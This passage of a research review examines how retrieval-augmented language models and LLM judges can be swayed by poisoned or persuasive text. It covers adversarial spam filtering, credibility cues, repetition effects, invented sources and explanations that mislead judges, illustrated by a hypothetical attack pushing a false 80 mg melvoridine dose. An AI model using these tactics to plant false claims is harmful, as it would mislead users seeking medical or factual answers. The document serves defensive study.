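The best evidence is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would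 complete the job.

Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier period and then removed the written signal. Without it, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Although this is a simulation of job applicants rather than attackers, it shows that readers can lose a useful signal even if nobody sets out to deceive them. Alternatives to text may not make up for the loss, since workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

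Making a signal easier to imitate doesn't always destroy it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people of high and low ability can buy AI help with a piece of writing. The help narrows the difference in how hard the writing is for each group. In some cases both groups submit the same work, so the reader can't tell them apart. In others the high-ability group still stands out, but only by producing much more than before, and the extra effort can outweigh what the AI saves. Vaccari contrasts writing with "hard signals", such as a supervised work trial, where AI is less able to replace the person's own work.

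### Classifiers that expect attackers

Computer scientists studied the same problem in spam filters long before language models. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game. The filter, naive Bayes, weights each word by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and adds up the weights. The spammer knows the weights and looks for the cheapest changes that get a message through, but makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth.

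On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. When the simulated spammer could add about 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checked whether each incoming message might be a disguised version of another spam message. That filter missed only 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

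This is a success for a defense that reads only the text, but it depends on favourable assumptions. The filter was built using knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer assumed that the filter was the ordinary one. The spammer was also limited to 20 words, whereas a language model can now rewrite an entire page for almost no money. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

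Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, made the role of cost more explicit. In their game, Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects, and Contestant, who sees the rule, may change from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected changes only if reaching an accepted *y* costs less than 2. Their opening example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, which parents can buy.

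Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each book costs 0.02. A family will buy at most 99 more, so the school can require 200, which a family with 101 books will reach but a family with 100 won't. This rule admits exactly the families the school wants, although many of them have to buy books they don't need. If books cost a hundredth as much, the school has to require 10,100. If books are free, every family can meet any requirement, so the school can only accept everyone or reject everyone.

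Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for a broad class of costs that includes the book example. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, even locally optimal rules cannot be found efficiently. Hardt and colleagues also do not think that keeping the rule secret is a lasting solution.

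### The false claim has to stay

However easy writing becomes, some changes still defeat the attacker's purpose. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer won't alter a message so much that it stops selling the product. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware, which is pointless without the link. The attacker in the melvoridine example can change the tone, the layout and every reference, but the text has to lead the assistant to answer 80 mg. Changing the dose to 40 mg would get the text past any competent check, but it would also end the attack.

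Claim verification can therefore work where credibility scoring fails. In Spence's terms, an attacker who removes the false claim loses everything the attack was worth. The attacker can still make verification harder, for instance by choosing a claim on which there is little evidence or by wording it too vaguely to check. But a vague claim is less likely to produce the exact answer the attacker wants.

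### Attackers who don't adapt

Many attackers will never revise anything. Some people who post false texts don't know that a filter exists, or don't care whether an AI system believes them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the all-knowing attacker that Dalvi and colleagues assumed unrealistic, and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. But they found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as naive Bayes does. Limiting queries can slow this down.

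The filter from the earlier example still helps when only some attackers revise their texts. If half of the poisoned documents come from attackers who revise, 0.64% of the documents that pass are poisoned, compared with 1% without a filter. The filter stops reducing that share only when revised texts make up more than about 93% of the poisoned documents. The value of the reduction also depends on which texts get through, because an attacker who revises probably has a specific target, and a false answer to a dosage question may do more harm than a hundred careless posts about other things.

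### Who pays for a stricter threshold

Raising the threshold will stop more careless false texts, but it will also reject more honest ones, and it will affect some honest writers more than others. Garland's analysis of AI detectors in universities gives an example. Suppose 10% of students write in a way that is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then wrongly flag at least 75% of what those students write. Even if it never flags anyone else, that comes to 7.5% of all students, or 750 in a university of 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the distances.

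Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so the essays were more likely to pass as human once an AI had edited them. Those detectors are old now, and Schnell also cites later ones, built for a graduate admissions test, that showed no bias against non-native speakers.

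A credibility filter can also misjudge people who write plainly. The pharmacist's "No. 40 mg. Read the label" looks a lot like a careless false post because it is short, blunt and unsourced. If the operator raises the threshold, the attacker can add another reference to the clinical summary, but the pharmacist doesn't know there is a threshold.

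## Which cues people and models take as signs of reliability

To get a high credibility score, an attacker has to know which features of a text raise it. Features that make people trust a text, such as the reference in the melvoridine summary, may not affect a language model's rating in the same way. Researchers have studied these cues in people for much longer than in models, and some of their findings about people also apply to models.

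### What people notice on a web page

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to comment on how credible two live websites on a similar topic seemed. Visual design, such as layout, fonts and colours, came up in 46.1% of the comments, the accuracy of the information in 14.3%, the tone of the writing in 9.0%, and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%.

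People had named different criteria in an earlier poll of 1,500 American internet users. They called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility, but fewer than 1% of the comments in the later study mentioned privacy policies. In Fogg and colleagues' account, a reader has to notice a feature and then interpret it as a good or bad sign, so even a very informative feature has no effect if nobody looks at it. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts judging sites in their own fields cared less about appearance and more about the breadth, depth and quality of the information.

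The comments record what people noticed in 2002, but not whether they judged the sites correctly. *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (Metzger, Flanagin and Medders, 2010) used focus groups and also found that people relied on quick rules of thumb. Participants relied heavily on other people's opinions, which a page's author doesn't write.

A model in a RAG system often receives only the extracted text of a page, without the design that nearly half of the comments mentioned. Of the features Fogg and colleagues counted, the model receives mainly those that a writer can change by editing the text.

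### Fact-checkers leave the page

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants could spend up to five minutes on each of two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. Both sites had a professional logo and a motto.

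Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most of the students preferred the College. Wineburg and McGrew scored each person's conclusions about the College from 0 to 2. The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the site to examine it. The fact-checkers read laterally, glancing at the page and then opening new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's landing page before searching for its name, and went back to the article only after reading about the group elsewhere for more than a minute.

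The historians' mistake is understandable. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, which discusses Wineburg's later book, many of them went by superficial features such as fonts and footnotes. Scholarly publishing has several safeguards against false citations, and historians are used to relying on them. An unfamiliar website has none. In Spence's terms, a footnote is a signal that is fairly hard to fake in a journal but takes no effort to fake on a web page, and it looks the same in both places.

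The fact-checkers succeeded by using information from outside the text. A scorer that sees only the text has to judge it by its contents, however capable the model is. But the study included only ten fact-checkers, and the researchers picked a case in which a quick search turned up plenty of information about the publisher. Someone who looks up a week-old website may find nothing, or may find pages that the site's creator wrote.

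### Style can reveal the author without revealing the truth

People also use poor cues to judge whether a machine wrote something. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, who could not tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but anyone can ask a model to include these.

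In *A moral Turing test*, researchers used GPT-3.5 to shorten moral judgments written by an older model, davinci-002, and to add typos. A new group of 77 people then detected the machine-written judgments less often. Typos usually make a text look less careful, but here they helped it pass as human. The same feature can therefore count for or against a text, depending on what the reader is trying to find out.

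Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't show whether the text is true. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020), by Tal Schuster and colleagues, tested detectors that rely on writing style. They could identify text from a language model, but they couldn't distinguish honest uses of the model, such as help with editing, from uses that introduced false information. People may write differently when they are trying to deceive, but a language model's style stays much the same whatever its user intends. If a pharmacist and an attacker each ask a model to edit a note about melvoridine doses, a style detector may correctly flag both notes without indicating which dose is right.

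### Which of two paragraphs a model sides with

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) measured how models choose between conflicting texts. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages on both sides. From each page they took the 512-token passage most similar to the question. They then gave a model the question with one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer.

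Their measure is the win-rate, the share of such contests in which the model's answer agrees with a given paragraph. For a paragraph *p* that supports "yes" on a question *q*,

WR(*p*, *q*) = E[**1**(*f*(*p*, *p*′, *q*) = yes)]

Here *f* is the model's answer, *p*′ is a paragraph that supports "no", and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all opposing paragraphs. Each pair appears in both orders, because the order can bias the model. Suppose the question is whether adults can safely take 80 mg of melvoridine a day. If the clinical summary is paired with five opposing paragraphs in both orders and the model answers "yes" in 7 of the 10 trials, the summary's win-rate is 0.7.

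The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1. They date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

A paragraph's readability and number of different words had no clear relation to its win-rate. Its similarity to the question was strongly related to win-rate for every model except GPT-4, for which the researchers had only 38 samples.

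Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs to see what changed a model's answer. Some edits changed the style, for instance by adding scientific references or making the text more objective, technical or confident. Others tied the text more closely to the question, for instance by adding a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, the style edits made no difference or lowered the win-rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

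Some of the style edits may have been at a disadvantage because rewriting a paragraph can remove words it shares with the question. The longest run of shared words averaged 2.41 words in paragraphs that only had an author's contact details added, and 1.97 in those rewritten in technical language. Lost relevance might therefore explain part of the drop for the technical versions. It probably doesn't explain why adding references failed to help, since the longest run in those paragraphs still averaged 2.38 words.

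Fake references can't fool a model that ignores references and relies on relevance, but this helps a defender only slightly, because relevant text is just as easy to write. An attacker already has to match the question for the retriever to select the page.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate the credibility of each text from one to five, and found little relation between these ratings and the win-rates. Many scoring defenses depend on this kind of rating. The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because a score is useful only if it sometimes overrides what the model would otherwise believe. Contested questions also have no agreed answer to show whether the ratings or the choices were better. But the result means a developer can't learn which pages will sway a model by asking it which look credible.

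### Invented newspapers and government offices

The paragraphs in that experiment came without web addresses or publication dates, so the models had little information about who had published them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source and kept the style fixed. They used fictional people, places and organisations so that no model could have prior knowledge of them. For each one, they made two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, attributed the tables to different sources, and asked the model a multiple-choice question about that detail.

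The sources were also fictional. They included government offices and newspapers in invented places, made-up social-media handles, and combinations of common first and last names. To measure how much a source mattered, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of an answer with and without the source labels:

SP = P(*A* | sources named) − P(*A* | no sources named)

where *A* is the answer in the first table. If a model gives *A* a probability of 50% without labels, and 62% when *A* comes from a government office and the other answer from a social-media user, then SP is 12 percentage points in favour of the government office.

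In tests of 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social-media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

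None of these government offices or newspapers exists. The models were responding to a name or a circulation figure in the prompt, and an attacker can type either into a page, as with "Hartmann et al." in the clinical summary. A real system can often do better by recording the web address it fetched the page from.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, the two were in opposite directions. Fogg and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said and what they did. This gap is a reason to test a defense on the answers a system gives rather than on the standards it states.

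### Saying it twice

Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government office and social media, then added support for the social-media claim in one of three ways. The table shows how much this shifted the models' preferences on average, compared with giving them one table from each source.

| Support for the social-media claim | Average shift, in percentage points | Source the models preferred |
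|---|---|---|
| Two different users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| The same user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two different users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

The models mostly responded to seeing the same text again, not to the number of independent sources. If the number of sources had mattered most, the first and third cases would have had similar effects, because two users support the claim in both. An attacker therefore only needs to show the model the same text twice, without inventing a second source.

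Telling models to consider the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition, and also told it to take credibility into account. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. They note that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in their experiment, but copies of a claim on the web are rarely identical.

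In these experiments, the models had to choose without step-by-step reasoning. Adding a "can't be answered" option did not change the ranking for 11 of the 13 models. Most of them rarely chose it, although nothing in the tables showed which claim was right. A reasoning model might notice that it was reading the same table twice, but the study didn't test any.

### False advice in hospital notes and on social media

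A study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, seems to show that a text's format strongly affects whether models accept false claims in it. The researchers gave models false medical claims and asked whether the text contained anything incorrect or fabricated. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted 46% of the false claims in hospital discharge notes and only 9% of those in social-media posts. Across all the material, they accepted 32%.

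Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. A Lancet commentary, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Several news reports give the same figures as the commentary, so the larger numbers are probably right.

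*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that physicians added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. For the social-media material, physicians selected 140 examples of misinformation from posts on public forums. The two sets therefore contained different false claims, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of format. Science-Based Medicine incorrectly describes the comparison as the same claims in two styles.

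Differences in the claims themselves could explain much of the gap between the notes and the posts. One of the discharge notes told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The advice is wrong but sounds ordinary, and few people have ever had reason to refute it. The social-media posts included a claim about inserting garlic into the rectum, which most models could reject on its content alone. The posts also repeated rumours that were already circulating, so the models may have seen corrections of some of them in training. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, says in the press release that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct, but the comparison between notes and posts can't establish this.

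Another part of the study, which comes closer to isolating a single cue, presented each claim once with a neutral question and again with wording based on each of ten logical fallacies. An appeal to authority, in which a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience endorsed the claim, raised acceptance from 32% to 35%. A warning that one bad consequence would lead to another raised it to 34%. Most of the other fallacies lowered acceptance or made little difference. An appeal to popularity, which suggested that everyone agreed with the claim, cut it to about one in eight.

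An invented clinician therefore helped the false claim by only three percentage points on average, and a crude appeal to popularity hurt it. This agrees with the likelihood ratios discussed earlier. An attacker would presumably leave out the appeal to popularity.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. Models fine-tuned for medicine did worse than general-purpose ones. GPT-4o was an old model when the study came out, so the best current models probably accept fewer of these particular claims. The study doesn't show whether they would be harder to fool with a new claim in a convincing format.

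### Judging how much a result should count

A model can also misjudge evidence that nobody has tried to make persuasive. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. The models read short summaries of up to 16 related experiments, then estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. All the summaries came from published data and had a uniform format, so neither the prose nor a journal's reputation could influence the estimates.

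The frontier models in the test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are much newer than the models in the other experiments. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. But their probabilities were poor. Igoe and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Neither model did significantly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%, the share of hypotheses that were true.

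The models also changed their minds too much. Igoe and colleagues measured each change as a weight of evidence,

*w* = logit(*p* after) − logit(*p* before), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and checked whether changes of that size were justified by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the result as a slope *β*, which is 1 if the changes are the right size and less than 1 if they are too large. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 80% after reading one result, so its odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1. If *β* is 0.5, the result justified a rise only to 2:1, or 67%. Every model had a *β* below 1. It was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning, and the frontier models fell between that and 0.89, the value for a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task.

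If the same is true of ordinary prose, a page reporting one fabricated trial could sway a model more than a real trial of that size should. The experiment doesn't test this, because all its evidence was genuine and in summary form. It does show that recent models can have trouble weighing evidence even when the style and sources aren't misleading. The trained version of Qwen3 shows that developers can reduce the problem, although its ability to rank hypotheses did not carry over well to areas of biology it wasn't trained on.

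### A disease whose papers said it was made up

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who spent too long at a screen. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. At least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the papers included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

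By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was explaining that blue light caused it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations. Researchers also cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed article as if the condition were real.

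The case shows that a false claim in the form of a research paper can get into a chatbot's answers even if the paper contradicts itself, but not that the format was responsible. Osmanovic Thunström found that the systems had also picked up the blog posts, and nobody tested blog posts alone against preprints alone. She chose a fake university and a fake researcher because she expected them to make the claim seem credible. That was a reasonable guess, but the case has no comparison to confirm it.

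It is even weaker evidence about credibility scoring, because there is no sign that any of the chatbots used such a defense. A model that read either preprint in full and rated it would very likely have given it a low score. The preprints contained jokes, such as thanking the crew of a starship, that the attacker in the melvoridine example would leave out. If anything, these jokes made the preprints an easy test for a scorer that saw them. But a system that retrieves short passages, as in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, might retrieve a paragraph about symptoms without the sentence admitting that the paper is fake. The peer-reviewed article that cited the preprint would have looked respectable to any scorer, since its authors apparently believed what they wrote.

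### Why the findings seem to disagree

Wan and colleagues found that scientific references did little to make a text more convincing, while Schuster and colleagues found that an institution's name influenced every model they tested. These results are compatible because a reference inside a paragraph and a label stating who published it are different cues, and neither study varied both.

The models' prior knowledge probably matters too. In the experiments with fictional people and places, a model could judge a claim only by its source and how often it saw the claim. In the medical study, it could often recognise that a claim was false, and a senior clinician's endorsement had only a small effect. This suggests that cues have the most influence where the model knows least, which is also where TrustRAG's comparison with memory offers the least protection. The better results of larger models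 fit this explanation, but better safety training could also explain them. None of the studies varied a model's knowledge and the credibility cues separately.

The studies also differ in whether the models had to choose an answer, rate a text or search it for errors. Wan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues both found that a model's explicit judgments of credibility could differ from its choices. A cue that doesn't change a model's answer might still raise the score it gives a text, and models that grade answers do give extra credit for citations and polish.

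None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would put one false claim into several formats, under several publishers' names, and record both the credibility score and the final answer. The experiments on style and named sources used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how much a hedge or an invented trial would make the melvoridine summary more credible to today's frontier models.

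## How LLM judges are swayed by style, citations and explanations

Researchers have studied LLM judges most closely as graders of answers. These studies are closer to credibility scoring than most of the experiments in the previous section, because the model has to rate a text rather than just use it. But a judge of helpfulness may respond to some cues differently from a judge of reliability.

### Invented references

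In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a made-up reference changes which of two answers a judge prefers. They took 150 pairs of answers, had a language model add an invented source to one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge gave the same verdict as before. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the answers stay the same, so Ye and colleagues also had them judge unaltered pairs twice.

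| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after an invented reference | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The reference changed many of ChatGPT's verdicts but almost none of GPT-4 Turbo's. With only 150 pairs, the difference for Claude 3.5 could be due to chance.

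These figures count every changed verdict, including any in which the judge spotted the fake citation and marked the answer down. But Ye and colleagues describe cases in which the judge's written reasons openly favoured an answer for its citations, so at least some of the changes helped the answer with the fake. Wan and colleagues found that adding references didn't make a paragraph more convincing to the models they tested. An invented reference probably helps with some judges and does little with others.

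Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for possible bias in the material before judging began. Each identified the invented authority 84% of the time. This figure covers only material that contained a bias, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Tone, length and one wrong fact

Tone had a larger effect than references in the same experiments. Ye and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions, each with one better answer. When the six judges saw an unchanged pair again, they gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time. After a model rewrote one answer in an emotional tone, that fell to between 65% and 80%. Judges became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse one was, so they were penalizing emotional tone. Making an answer longer without improving it had a smaller effect, with 88% to 98%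 of verdicts unchanged.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared how much an LLM judge penalizes bad style and false statements. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. They took the answers of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model that scored well on the benchmark and made several versions of the full set, each with one kind of change. To add false statements, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for instance from "always" to "never". GPT-4o mini made the stylistic changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim, and also acted as the judge.

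| Change made to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, colourless wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic tone therefore lowered the score about seven times as much as a false statement. This is partly because the judge could detect the sarcasm from the text alone but needed knowledge of the subject to detect the error, and one wrong fact may be a small part of a long answer. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, even by 2024 standards. Still, a credibility scorer has the same problem whenever it rates a claim it can't check. Penalties like these would lower the score of the pharmacist's blunt reply about melvoridine rather than that of the attacker's clinical summary.

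In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues told judges to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They didn't tell the judges how much each criterion should count. Across the models being compared, the style rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The four judges were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2023 and 2024.

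A judge may form an overall impression first and then choose a style rating to match, and correctness was also strongly correlated with the verdict, so the 0.999 correlation doesn't show that style drove the verdict. Still, asking a model for separate ratings doesn't guarantee that it forms them separately. If a credibility prompt lists "accuracy" and "tone" as two criteria, the model could easily report one impression twice.

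Ordinary training can exploit these preferences without an attacker. The Llama model in the experiment had been trained by preference optimization towards answers that raters prefer. That training raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%.

### Hedging

LLM judges seem to penalize hedges like those in the clinical summary, which many readers would take as a sign of care. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested judges on answers containing epistemic markers, phrases that express how sure the writer is. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to these phrases. The judges tended to mark answers down for containing them, and did so more for expressions of uncertainty than for expressions of confidence.

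If judges penalize hedges, the attacker would do better to delete them from the summary, which takes no more effort than adding them did. An honest author who is unsure can't delete them without misleading readers, so the penalty falls mostly on honest texts. A developer could tell the scorer to reward hedging instead, but then the attacker would put the hedges back. Lee and colleagues studied judges of answers, and a model asked specifically about credibility might penalize hedges less, but an attacker who can see the scores would soon find out whether it does.

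### Persuasive language in wrong solutions

Persuasive language can sway LLM judges even in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong however it is worded. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to otherwise identical solutions and gave them to 14 judges. The language inflated the judges' scores for wrong solutions by up to about 8% on average. Larger models weren't much more resistant, and prompts designed to counter the persuasion did not remove the effect. Attackers can use similar language against fact-checkers, which have evidence to compare a claim with.

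### When the evidence is in front of the judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether an ordinary explanation, without persuasive rhetoric, makes a judge accept a wrong answer. Their judges were multimodal models, which read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and labeled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues counted the first two labels as rejection and the other two as acceptance.

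The judge in this test has the evidence it needs. If a chart shows that an answer is wrong, adding an explanation doesn't make the answer right. A credibility scorer usually has less evidence, so the judge's task should, if anything, be easier.

The main set, part of a benchmark called JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, so the wrong answers were a model's own mistakes. Cai and colleagues then kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the text that came with them:

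- A plain explanation justified the answer in 80 to 100 words. For a question about the second-lowest line on a chart, for example, it went through the lines from the bottom up.
- A reasoning trace was the text that GPT-5.4 mini had produced while working out the answer.
- A persuasive explanation rewrote the trace using one of 41 persuasion techniques.
- A vacuous explanation talked about careful examination and key visual elements without mentioning anything specific to the question.
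- A mismatched explanation came from a different question in the same field.

When answers came without explanations, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong ones on average. Plain explanations lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, reasoning traces by 13.8 and persuasive explanations by 12.5. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for a vacuous one.

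The amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation made no measurable difference. Three language models rated it, and across the 41 techniques their ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the drop in rejections. In one version of the test, threats, the technique with the most rhetoric, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the technique with the least, lowered it by 14.4. Citing an authority's endorsement lowered it by 11 to 12 points, slightly less than a plain explanation that cited nobody. A filter that looks for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

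Of the two control texts, vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter and mismatched ones made them much stricter, so an explanation has to support the particular answer to make judges more lenient. An attacker can meet this requirement easily, because a language model can write specific support for almost anything. Cai and colleagues also told the writing model not to invent visual details, a restriction that a real attacker would ignore.

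Knowing the answer makes a judge harder to sway with a persuasive explanation, but doesn't fully protect it. On another 70 questions, the judges averaged 93.2% correct when they answered the questions themselves. They rejected 83.7% of deliberately wrong answers that had no explanation, and about 77% when a persuasive explanation was added. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, yet its rejection rate fell by 7.2 points. The average drop was about half the drop on the main set, which fits the earlier suggestion that cues have most influence where a model knows least.

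In a separate test on everyday photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named, so when the answer was wrong, the box marked the wrong object. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 73.0% with no explanation to 57.5% with a plain explanation, and to 50.3% when the box was added. The box is rather like a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because it shows where to look without making the answer more correct.

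### A lower bar, but no better eyesight

Explanations also made the judges reject fewer correct answers. With plain explanations, the average rate of such rejections fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations may have helped the judges in some cases and misled them in others, or the judges may have become more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two possibilities.

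Imagine that every answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which varies from answer to answer. Correct answers tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold. One number, *d*′, measures how far apart the two groups are. The other, *c*, measures how high the threshold is. Cai and colleagues calculate them as

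*d*′ = *z*(CRR) − *z*(IRR)

*c* = ½[*z*(CRR) + *z*(IRR)]

CRR is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and IRR is the share of correct answers it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. A judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones rejects both equally often and has a *d*′ of 0. A judge with a lower *c* accepts answers more readily.

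Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers and 20.7% of correct ones when it saw no explanations. Since *z*(0.406) is −0.24 and *z*(0.207) is −0.82,

*d*′ = −0.24 + 0.82 = 0.58 and *c* = ½(−0.24 − 0.82) = −0.53

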